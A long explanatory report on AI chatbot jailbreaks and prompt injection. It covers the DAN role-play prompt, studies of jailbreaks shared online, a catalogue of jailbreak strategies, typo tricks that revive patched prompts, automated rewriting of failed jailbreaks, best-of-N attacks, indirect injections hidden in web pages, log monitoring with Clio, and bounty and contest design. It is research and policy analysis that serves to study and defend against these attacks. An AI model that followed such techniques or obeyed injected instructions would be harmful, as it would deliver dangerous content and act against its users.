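# Learning from public attacks on AI chatbots, and what companies disclose about jailbreaks and misuse

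## Jailbreaks, misuse and who gets to see them

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. The companies that train these models and offer them to users are called developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers do not want their models to help anyone build a bomb or break into a hospital's network, so they train the models to refuse such requests. They also filter inputs and outputs, monitor how people use the service, and ban accounts. These measures are called safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards should prevent.

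Developers look for jailbreaks before they release a model. This is called red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others exploit them. No team of testers can try everything that millions of users will try, so new attacks keep turning up after release. How companies and researchers handle knowledge of these attacks depends largely on contracts, company policy and practices developed in software security over more than thirty years.

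Misuse means using a model to cause harm, and it doesn't require a jailbreak. A fraudster who asks for a polite email in good English is misusing the model, even without getting past any safeguard. Jailbreaking a chatbot isn't always misuse either, since someone may do it out of curiosity and hurt nobody.

### How a model refuses, and how people get past it

Developers train a model to refuse after it has learned to produce text. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training makes the kind they preferred more likely, including refusals of dangerous requests. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study of jailbreak prompts that users shared online, describes a further layer of protection outside the model. This layer consists of safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers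 and block those they classify as harmful. An attacker then has to get past several systems with one request.

Classifiers also block some harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose. These errors are called false positives. A developer can usually stop more attacks by accepting more false positives, so it has to decide how many to accept.

The model and the classifier both learn from examples of what to refuse and what to allow, not from a complete list of rules. Each learns a boundary that roughly fits those examples. The same request can be phrased in endless ways, and either may misclassify a phrasing unlike any of the examples. Better data makes the boundary more accurate, but no model generalises perfectly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes that every model is vulnerable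 in principle.

"Do Anything Now", or DAN, was a block of text that ChatGPT users passed around in 2022 and 2023. It set up a role-play in which the model's rules supposedly did not apply. ChatGPT would refuse a dangerous question asked alone but answer it when the DAN text was attached. CNAS classes DAN as a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works for a wide range of forbidden requests, because the same text worked for hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and sexual content.

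A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one or a few forbidden behaviours. Someone with a universal jailbreak can paste it in front of each new question, while someone with a narrow one has to start again when the question changes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a narrow jailbreak is still dangerous if it opens a high-risk field. Both advocate reform. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release.

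Safeguards have improved unevenly since DAN. According to CNAS, by January 2026 testers had spent over 1,700 hours red teaming one set of Anthropic's defences and made 198,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, although they did find narrow ones. In April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The two results do not show a trend, because the systems and attacks were different, but they do suggest that a developer can make jailbreaks harder to find until a better method of attack makes them easier to find again.

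### Four kinds of information about an attack

A company can tell the public about a jailbreak without revealing how to reproduce it. The jailbreak's existence, how it works, what it unlocked, and who used it for harm are separate facts that are known to different people and carry different risks.

The least dangerous fact to disclose about a jailbreak is that it exists. For example, customers and lawmakers can learn that AISI got past GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, but nobody can repeat the attack from that fact alone. Disclosing it still carries a little risk, because attackers learn that searching for a jailbreak is worth the effort.

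An attacker gains most from knowing how the jailbreak works. That knowledge ranges from a general description of a technique to a finished prompt that anyone can paste. Ordinary users have much of this knowledge. In-the-wild prompts are those that users write and share or use themselves, rather than those researchers make for a study. Shen and colleagues collected such prompts over a year and found 1,405 jailbreaks among them. Some sharing is public, as on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which drew 12,800 members in six months. Some happens on Discord, in chat servers that people join through an invitation link, and a developer learns of it only if somebody goes in to look.

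Developers also bring in testers under contract, who know how their own attacks work, often before the model is released to the public. These testers may be private organisations such as FAR.AI or government bodies such as AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their agreement with the developer determines what they may share. A government can learn of a weakness directly through such a body; otherwise it relies on what companies and researchers choose to report.

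To judge what a jailbreak unlocked, an expert has to read the model's actual answers. Instructions for a weapon may sound convincing but be wrong, or be correct but already available in any university library. The useful measure is capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The person who found the jailbreak has the answers but may know no chemistry, and even the developer may not have seen them. According to CNAS, Anthropic said in June 2026 that it had only "verbal evidence" of the jailbreak that led the US government to restrict its model Claude Fable 5.

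Outsiders know least about who uses jailbreaks to cause harm. Developers normally run public chatbots on computers they control, so they can log conversations and link them to accounts. A researcher who discovers a jailbreak prompt cannot tell who else is using it. Developers publish some of what they learn in threat reports, which describe misuse they have detected and stopped. Evidence also comes from people involved in the misuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports, including statements by former members, that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its people in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks.

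No single party is sure to have all of this. The developer comes closest, but it is also the party that published failures embarrass.

### What software security had already worked out

Software companies met the same problem decades earlier with vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in a program that let an attacker do things its security rules forbid. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread across the small internet of the day, whose users mostly knew and trusted one another. A computer scientist quoted in Communications of the ACM called it the point "when scale overtook trust". Within weeks the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh set up what became the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at the direction of the US defence research agency DARPA.

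CERT/CC received vulnerability reports and passed them to the vendor, the company behind the product. It then told the public that the vulnerability existed and where to find a patch, but not how the vulnerability worked. Vixie (1994) defended this practice in *Re: Pro Disclosure*, a message to the Bugtraq mailing list, arguing that it is a good service if vendors hear of a vulnerability before everybody else does. But he also said that attackers had generally been using the vulnerability before anyone told CERT/CC, and that some vendors ignored the warning.

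Bugtraq had opened in 1993 on the opposite principle, full disclosure, which means publishing all the details of a vulnerability to everyone at once, typically with an exploit (code that carries out the attack). Rauch (1999) argued for it in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*. He wrote that the honest person who reports a vulnerability is often not the first to find it, and that exploits tend to surface between the report and the patch anyway. He also argued that programmers learn from the details, and gave the example of the buffer overrun, in which a program copies in more data than it has room for. Ten new exploits of this type had appeared every week, he wrote, until open discussion taught programmers to avoid the mistake and new ones became rare. Rauch was a founder of SecurityFocus, which ran Bugtraq, and he gave no counts to support those figures. He conceded that full disclosure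 puts dangerous code into irresponsible hands, and noted that many contributors warned the vendor before they posted.

Most vendors preferred what they called responsible disclosure, in which the finder tells only the vendor until a patch is out, but this gave vendors no reason to hurry. In June 2000 a hacker who went by the name Rain Forest Puppy published a set of rules for dealings between finders and vendors, which the University of Fribourg describes as the first attempt to formalise the matter. In October, CERT/CC (2000) adopted a policy of publishing every vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed, and sooner if attackers were already exploiting it. It still refused to distribute exploits because, in its experience, few people benefit from them compared with the number harmed by malicious users. It also rejected indefinite secrecy, because finders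 who see no orderly route to publication often go public on their own to pressure the vendor to act. ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000) presented the change as the possible end of a fight that had lasted more than a decade.

The name "coordinated disclosure" caught on later. In Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Katie Moussouris proposed dropping the word "responsible" as too subjective. Microsoft kept the private report and the wait for a patch, but accepted that the finder and vendor might release details early once attacks were under way, which outsiders can observe for themselves. Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) reduces it to two questions that everyone who knows of a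 vulnerability keeps asking: what should I do about it, and who else needs to know what, and when? CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline, but 90 days has become usual elsewhere, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a survey of current practice.

An embargo is a limited period in which the parties keep a finding private so that the developer can fix it. CERT/CC describes it as a social agreement between independent parties. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids the signer to reveal the findings, possibly forever. In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and American, British, Dutch and Japanese partners issued *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, which advises companies against blanket NDAs. It also warns that long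 embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the same flaw independently and anyone who knows about it can leak it.

Companies can also offer finders payment and legal protection. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, though according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure*, most such programmes let the company decide whether to publish. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith. In CISA's sample wording, the company treats the research as authorised and promises to say so if a third party takes legal action. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* told US federal agencies that without clear assurances, some finders fear reprisal and never report. People who test chatbots have reason to share that fear, because asking for harmful output breaks the developer's usage rules and, as Barton-Cooper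 and Gleave note, companies often exclude jailbreaks from the security programmes that offer safe harbour.

### Openness and secrecy when the product is a chatbot

Jailbreak researchers have adopted some of this etiquette. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations, and one of the five had acknowledged the message by the time they submitted their paper. But a chatbot differs from installed software in ways that do not all favour the same side.

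Vendors of installed software have to tell customers about a security flaw because the customers have to apply the patch. A chatbot's developer can change the model or its classifiers on its own servers, without users doing anything. Householder and colleagues observe that operators of websites and cloud services can fix problems the same way, often without any public disclosure. The need to get customers to patch, one of the oldest arguments for publication, is therefore much weaker for chatbots. Other arguments still hold. Fixing one jailbreak leaves other weaknesses in the safeguards, and the same technique may work on a competitor's model, so other developers and outside researchers can still learn from the details. Outsiders also need some of those details to check a company's claims about its safeguards.

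Attackers can also use published details more easily here than in software security. Many software exploits take some skill to use, but DAN only had to be copied and pasted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want far more openness than developers now allow, accept that posting a powerful jailbreak on social media is unsafe, because others could use it to extract dangerous information before the developer has fixed it. They object to keeping jailbreaks secret after they are fixed. They quote the terms of an Anthropic bounty programme that forbid participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without express consent, and they argue that such NDAs do more for a company's reputation than for public safety. Developers like to boast that their models withstand outside red teaming, and a confirmed universal jailbreak undermines that claim.

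Software vendors sometimes have the same motive. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* lists avoiding bad press and protecting trade secrets among vendors' reasons for keeping a vulnerability quiet, while some finders stay silent in the hope that malicious actors will not discover it. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company is withholding a jailbreak to protect the public or to avoid embarrassment. It is also hard to judge from past experience whether disclosing or withholding works better because, as CERT/CC notes, data on the results of non-disclosure are hard to get when the vulnerabilities stay hidden.

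## Collecting attacks from everyday public use

Once a chatbot is public, people find new attacks mainly in prompts that users post online, conversations that users donate to researchers, and the developer's own logs. Anyone can study the posted prompts and donated conversations. The logs are far larger, but hardly anyone outside the company can read them.

### Prompts that users post online

Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts that users had posted between December 2022 and December 2023. Their 14 sources included Reddit forums, Discord servers and websites where people swap prompts. They identified jailbreaks largely by the users' own labels, taking Reddit and Discord posts with tags such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass" and everything from a site devoted entirely to jailbreaks. They also reviewed prompts by hand. In total, they identified 1,405 jailbreaks, about 9% of the prompts. As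 a check, three people labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost completely.

This method misses any jailbreak that its author did not label as one. It also covers only the Discord servers that the researchers found. They searched a public directory for servers about ChatGPT and checked the 20 largest, six of which had channels for collecting prompts.

Many of the 1,405 jailbreaks were variants of one another. To group them, the researchers counted the single-character edits needed to turn each prompt into each of the others. They then linked the pairs that were similar enough and ran an algorithm that finds tightly linked groups. They called the resulting 131 groups of prompts "communities". About nine in ten communities had fewer than nine prompts, and these typically lasted 42 days and involved two accounts. The 11 larger ones lasted 208 days on average.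 One of these, which contained the original DAN prompt and its close variants, stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching against it.

Most of the people posting were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most active shared 36 jailbreaks across three Discord servers over 250 days.

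Shen and colleagues then tested how well the prompts worked. They took 13 forbidden scenarios from OpenAI's usage policy, such as malware, fraud and hate speech, and had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each. They put every question to the models five times with each of 55 jailbreaks, five from each of the 11 larger communities, for a total of 107,250 samples (13 × 30 × 5 × 55). They counted an attempt as a success if the model answered the question, for example with specific steps, and as a failure if it refused or only described the topic.

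GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT when it launched, answered 41% of the forbidden questions without a jailbreak. With a jailbreak it answered 69% on average, and with the most effective one 99.8%. The results for GPT-4 were almost the same. The rates varied widely between scenarios, because OpenAI's policy also restricted topics on which the models rarely refused to answer. GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the questions about political lobbying without a jailbreak, and the average jailbreak lowered that to 90%, since some of the prompts were so badly designed that the model refused. Its training had worked on questions about illegal activity, but the average jailbreak raised the rate there from 5% to 52%, and the best one raised it to 100%. The results for illegal activity are a better measure of how much jailbreaks helped someone with a dangerous question, although a detailed answer may still be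 wrong.

Five of the jailbreaks succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. That doesn't prove it worked for all of that time, because the researchers ran their main tests on March 2023 versions of the models. They also tested the June and November versions of GPT-3.5, and the average success rate fell from 69% on the March version to 67% on the June version and 10% on the November version.

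OpenAI had not announced any new defence that would explain the drop. The researchers suspected there was one because the November version refused even to add one and one when the question came with a known jailbreak. It seemed to be reacting to the jailbreak's text, and changing that text did help. The most effective prompt's success rate had fallen to 48%, but random typos in a tenth of its words brought it back up to 86%. Three prompts from the smaller communities, two of them from Discord, still worked more than 80% of the time unchanged.

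It is unclear whether the researchers' own report contributed to this. They had received one acknowledgement, from LMSYS, the group behind the open model Vicuna, and none from OpenAI. OpenAI evidently reacted to the jailbreaks circulating at the time, but outsiders could learn this only by retesting the model.

These figures describe models from 2023, so they are not success rates for the chatbots of 2026. The newer results from Anthropic's testers and AISI measure how much effort skilled attackers need to find a new jailbreak, not how often a prompt copied from a forum works today. Shen and colleagues released their collection and planned to update it twice a year, because developers need fresh examples to test models or retrain classifiers.

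Public collections also tend to be late in getting the prompts that users guard most closely. Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the prompt-sharing websites 23 days later on average. From September 2023 the websites supplied about three quarters of new jailbreaks, which made collecting easier. But one community of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. The researchers traced the delay to Discord comments in which users asked each other not to post the prompts in public, to avoid detection. Any attacker who wants a jailbreak to keep working has the same reason to keep it private.

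### The people who write jailbreaks

The early jailbreakers were a small and mostly friendly group. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of them for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They approached the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. Some worked on professional red teams, but most attacked models in their own time.

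They gave curiosity and fun as their main reasons. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one of them said. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models in the open, and one wanted the public to see that OpenAI did not have its technology under control. Others liked the attention on social media or hoped someone would hire them to do it. These motives help explain why so much knowledge about attacks reached the public for free. Companies later tried to appeal to these motives with contests and rewards.

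Inie and colleagues catalogued 12 strategies and 35 techniques from the interviews. Such a catalogue stays useful longer than a collection of prompts. Interviewees described individual prompts as fragile because developers keep updating their models, but people can use a general approach, such as wrapping a request in fiction, to write new prompts when old ones stop working. The catalogue also preserved knowledge that could easily have been lost. Most interviewees kept no orderly record of what they had tried, and much of what the community knew existed only as screenshots scattered across the internet. Even professional red teamers built their tools from what they saw on Twitter, and developers used collections that a few enthusiasts maintained.

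The study sought people who shared their attacks openly, and nobody was likely to confess to a crime in a recorded interview, a limitation the paper acknowledges. All 28 participants described their intentions as harmless. That may well be true, but the interviews provide no evidence about people who jailbreak a model to commit fraud and keep quiet about it.

An experiment in *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that jailbreaking did not take unusual dedication, although the interviews might suggest it did. In the experiment, 92 participants from a range of backgrounds tried to write jailbreaks, and they often succeeded whether or not they knew much about language models. Participants who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher still tended to do better, according to Inie and colleagues, who discuss the experiment.

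Yu and colleagues had first collected 448 jailbreaks from many of the same forums and websites that Shen and colleagues used, and sorted them into ten patterns, such as giving the model a persona or presenting the request as research. Their participants came up with patterns that were not in the collection, so a developer that studies only what people post will miss some attacks that beginners can invent in one sitting.

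The researchers also built a system in which a language model rewrote failed jailbreaks and tested each new version. It turned 729 of 766 failed prompts into ones that drew out harmful content. The models in these experiments were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, all long since replaced, so the success rates are as dated as those of Shen and colleagues. But this kind of automation weakens the link between public forums and actual attacks, because an attacker with such a program doesn't need to visit a forum or share anything there.

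### Conversations that users donate

A forum post usually contains a finished prompt, without the failed attempts before it or the questions people asked with it afterwards. To see those, researchers need whole conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected one million of them by offering the public free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record their conversations anonymously and release them. The dataset also gives the time of each conversation, the user's country and state, and a hashed (scrambled) IP address. The paper found that it had a wider variety of potentially toxic uses than the other public datasets it was compared with.

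WildChat comes with tags that mark some conversations as adversarial or explicit, and researchers can use them either to find likely attacks or to exclude them. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of how chatbots fail ordinary users, removed the tagged conversations, which were mainly jailbreak attempts and sexual requests, before drawing its sample. That made sense for its question, but research on WildChat doesn't automatically add to knowledge about jailbreaks.

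Researchers can also search by similarity. *WildVis* (2024) presents a free tool that places conversations on a map, with similar ones close together, and lets the user filter them. Someone who has found one jailbreak can use the tool to look for similar ones, including versions that share few words with the original.

Donated conversations come from whoever uses the service that collects them. Another large dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from two public sites for trying out models, the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena, and covers 25 models, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026). *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) compared this dataset with WildChat and found more conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M that deliberately tested what models could and would do, and many requests in WildChat for image-generator prompts. Neither mix matched the Claude conversations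 it examined, so the share of jailbreaks in a donated dataset is a poor estimate of the share on a commercial chatbot.

Conversations collected this way may underrepresent or overrepresent serious misuse, and it is hard to know which. Criminals have good reason to avoid a service that announces it will publish their conversations, but free and anonymous access may appeal to people who don't want to risk their own accounts.

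The WildChat researchers kept collecting conversations, and a later version of the dataset, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used it to study how people's chatbot habits change. The study started with about 3.2 million conversations and removed 677,000 that probably came from shared networks, such as those in offices, where many people can have the same internet address. That left 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million hashed addresses, or fewer than two per address. The paper treats each address as a user but advises caution about any result that depends on this. Someone who returned from a different connection would look like a new person, which makes it difficult to follow one attacker over weeks of trial and error.

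The later part of the dataset also contains huge spikes in daily traffic, much of which did not look like people having conversations. The researchers therefore used only data from before September 2024. When their study appeared in May 2026, its newest conversations were more than a year and a half old. Even the full dataset ends too early to include attacks on any model released in 2026.

### What developers find in their own logs

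Developers, unlike researchers, have far more conversations than their staff could read, and these include medical worries, business plans and other things that users did not expect a stranger to see. Tamkin and colleagues describe Clio, the system Anthropic uses to address this. Clio uses language models to summarise conversations and groups them by subject, so that analysts can study the groups without reading what individual people wrote.

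Clio takes a sample of conversations, and a model writes a short description of each, such as what the user wanted. A second program converts each description into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means clustering, then groups conversations with similar numbers. A model gives each group a title and a summary, and Clio arranges the groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse. The main advantage for finding attacks that no tester thought of is that nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. Tamkin and colleagues tested the method on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose subjects they knew, and Clio placed 94% of them in the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

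Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model leaves private details out of its description of each conversation and its summary of each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, since a summary of three people's chats could identify them. A model then reads the group summaries and deletes any that still contain private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, the researchers found no private information in the remaining groups.

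When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops two of these protections by keeping the small groups and skipping the final check. Authorised staff can also trace the results back to individual accounts, because Anthropic can't ban an account it can't identify. Only a small number of employees can see these results, and Anthropic does not ban anyone based on a Clio group alone.

In one case, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that all used the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play. Anthropic investigated, concluded that someone was coordinating the accounts, and removed them. In another case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, and the abuse became visible only when Clio grouped them. Some of these attempts used formats that a simple search for matching text would have missed, but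 Clio caught them because it compares meaning.

Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how worrying each conversation was and compared the ratings with what the classifiers had flagged. The classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes, and they often missed sexual content when the user asked for a translation. They also flagged people who wanted help with a CV and Dungeons & Dragons players who were discussing monsters' combat statistics. The model's ratings can be wrong too, so the comparison can only point to likely errors. A missed conversation was also not necessarily a successful jailbreak, because Claude may have refused.

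Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is poorly suited to finding a single case of extreme misuse, as Tamkin and colleagues admit. This is a serious gap because one person with a working jailbreak and a plan to build a weapon could matter more than a thousand spammers. Clio also can't show what a user did with an answer after closing the chat, and finding no misuse in the logs doesn't prove that none occurred.

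### Thirty days of logs, and the objections to keeping them

A developer can only search logs it has kept. Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans, but many business customers had zero data retention contracts, under which it did not keep their prompts or Claude's answers. In June 2026, Anthropic ended that option for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires the company to keep prompts and answers for 30 days for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but lacks some of its safeguards.

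Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. A classifier that checks each request separately and keeps no record may block most of them without detecting that they belong to one attack. It may also miss a spying or extortion campaign split into many innocent-looking tasks. Later that month, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* presented retention as part of the company's defence against jailbreaks in general. Anthropic expected people to find some jailbreaks whatever it did, so it wanted to detect successful ones quickly and shut them down. It conceded that the policy had "real costs" with customers.

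Those customers had several objections. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the requirement overrode zero-retention agreements that companies had already negotiated. Banks, hospitals and law firms often work under rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal documents. A company that lets a new supplier store its data may also have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. Hackers can steal any sensitive conversations that are stored, and courts can demand them.

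Anthropic first responded by limiting access to the stored conversations. By default, none of its staff could read them. A small group of approved reviewers could open them only in certain cases, such as when an automated system had flagged something, and a log that the reviewers could not alter recorded every access. Anthropic would delete the conversations after 30 days unless a system had flagged them or the law required it to keep them. This did not satisfy everyone, because Anthropic would still hold the data.

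In September, Anthropic offered a different arrangement, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the logs in cloud storage they control, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords, but they can send warnings straight to the customer, whose staff investigate. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported this as a retreat under pressure from business customers. The Stack stressed that the monitoring remained and only control over the storage had changed. It also noted that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

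The title of Willing's article overstates the policy. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention is still the default, including for Claude Fable 5.2, which joined the list in November 2026. Eligible businesses can use zero retention for their own internal work, but only temporarily, while they wait for the new system, and Anthropic can withdraw the option if someone abuses it. Anthropic's classifiers still check these customers' requests as they arrive. But if Anthropic was right in June that some attacks show up only in stored data, it has accepted that it may miss those attacks among these customers for now.

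The new arrangement protects privacy better, but it changes who learns about a jailbreak. If a bank's security team handles a warning and no one at Anthropic reads the conversation, Anthropic may know that something suspicious happened without knowing what the prompt was. It would then have less information to help it fix the weakness for everyone else. How much this matters will depend on what customers choose to share.

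Summaries like Clio's could reveal private information even if nobody reads the original conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say that they cannot give a mathematical guarantee of privacy because Clio produces free text, so they rely on tests instead. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from such summaries. Developers have to take that risk more seriously as they publish more detail about how people use their chatbots.

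### What outsiders and developers cannot see

Shen and colleagues could measure how often a posted jailbreak would work, but not how many people used it. Hundreds of enthusiastic comments on a prompt don't show that it harmed anyone, and a criminal may have used a prompt for months without it ever leaving a private chat. Donated conversations record actual use, but only by people who agreed to let researchers record them.

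The developer can count the accounts that sent a given prompt, but only on its own service. A person who spreads a harmful project across several companies' chatbots may look harmless in each set of logs. When people run a model on their own computers, its developer can't see how they use it.

Developers publish very little of what they know about how people use their chatbots. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this partly to privacy and partly to companies' concern that competitors could learn about their customers from usage data. Developers' threat reports describe selected cases of misuse, but these don't show how common misuse is. If the number of jailbreaks posted on Reddit doubles, outsiders can't reliably tell whether more people are misusing chatbots or a forum has become popular with hobbyists. The developer could at least check its logs, but it has no general duty to disclose what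 it finds.

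## Inviting outsiders to attack a model

Developers can ask outsiders to attack a model and pay for what they find, rather than wait for attacks to appear on Reddit or in their logs. In an open contest, anyone can sign up and attack models from several companies for prizes. In a public demonstration, one company puts its defences online for a few days and challenges everyone to break them. Bug bounties for jailbreaks usually take only approved testers. Government bodies such as AISI test models by agreement with the developer, often with access that other outsiders don't get.

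Companies cite the results as evidence that their safeguards work. How much a result proves depends on the rules of the test, especially who took part and what counted as success.

### Setting the rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty that Anthropic ran to test a new kind of safety classifier. A language model generated the classifiers' training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, choosing them for their experience, available time and ethical judgement. It counted 183 as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three of their queries. An open test can attract more people and more kinds of attack, but the organiser has less control over who takes part.

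The organiser also has to decide what the testers should try to make the model do. Anthropic set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, all of them safe to show to the testers. The choice of questions greatly affected the results. More than 30 reports contained a reasonably detailed answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest.

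Grading is difficult because experts can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. Anthropic had a model without safeguards answer each question, and a language model turned those answers into a checklist of key facts. Another model then counted how many of these facts appeared in the answer a tester obtained. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half the average for the model without safeguards. Some testers learned to exploit this system by drawing out very long answers, which picked up points through volume, or by rewording a question until it sounded harmless. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful testers had mainly beaten the grading rather than the classifiers, although Anthropic was judging its own test.

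Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that bounty participants can't see the checklist used to grade them. In later tests, Anthropic gave participants old questions and the grading checklists for those questions, and found that submissions improved (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*).

The prizes influence what people look for. A contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, which gave people a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked, but a shorter prompt isn't necessarily more dangerous. Anthropic cared most about universal jailbreaks, so it paid up to $15,000 depending on how many of the ten questions a tester's method answered. Answers with half the detail were enough to earn the money, so testers had little reason to look for stronger attacks. Anthropic later raised the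 maximum to $35,000, paid less for narrower attacks, and added a bonus for more detailed answers.

Contest organisers often publish totals and describe common strategies but withhold most of the working attacks. Bounty participants usually sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the company decides what to publish.

### Open contests

Open contests date back to at least 2023, when HackAPrompt took place online and visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas attacked models from several developers. A much larger one ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on Gray Swan Arena, a website where people compete to break AI systems. Its sponsors included AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers at Gray Swan, AISI and other institutions reported the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

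The contest tested AI agents, models that can act through tools such as email or a web browser. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 invented scenarios, such as getting a shopping assistant to buy a gun for a 14-year-old. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour tested. An automated judge decided most cases, and participants could appeal to human experts. The prize fund was $171,800, or less than $3 for each successful attack.

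Many of those successes were indirect prompt injections rather than jailbreaks in the usual sense. The attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent's user may be the victim. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The lower figure is more relevant to the risk of people misusing a chatbot.

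Contest success rates also depend on what the organisers count. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later Gray Swan contest in which 464 participants held 271,588 chats with 13 models, submitted 67,634 attacks and succeeded 8,648 times. That is 3% of the chats but 13% of the submissions. Neither figure gives the chance that a determined attacker will eventually succeed, because an attacker can keep trying. When the organisers of the 2025 contest reused a selection of the best attacks, most models failed on nearly all the tested behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts.

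Participants' choices can also distort comparisons between models. If everyone attacks the most famous model, it will collect the most failures. The organisers of the later contest hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, so the model each person saw first was effectively random. OpenAI's o3 was added late to the 2025 contest, which may have made it look weaker because participants had already had weeks to practise.

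These contests have become routine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's prompt injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. Repeated rounds help developers keep their tests up to date, but the results are hard to compare when the models, tasks and participants' skills have all changed.

### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

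The testers in Anthropic's bounty spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the classifiers. The estimate came from usage logs, adjusted to match the hours that some testers reported, and the true figure could plausibly be between about 3,200 and 7,400. The testers submitted 113 reports and earned $95,000. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answers, but none contained answers to all ten.

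The classifiers in that test blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. No company could run a popular chatbot that way, so the result showed only that a very strict filter was hard to beat. Anthropic then built a version with far fewer false positives and opened it to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. The company's own web page about the project, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the results.

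Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the count apparently leaves out anyone who failed it.

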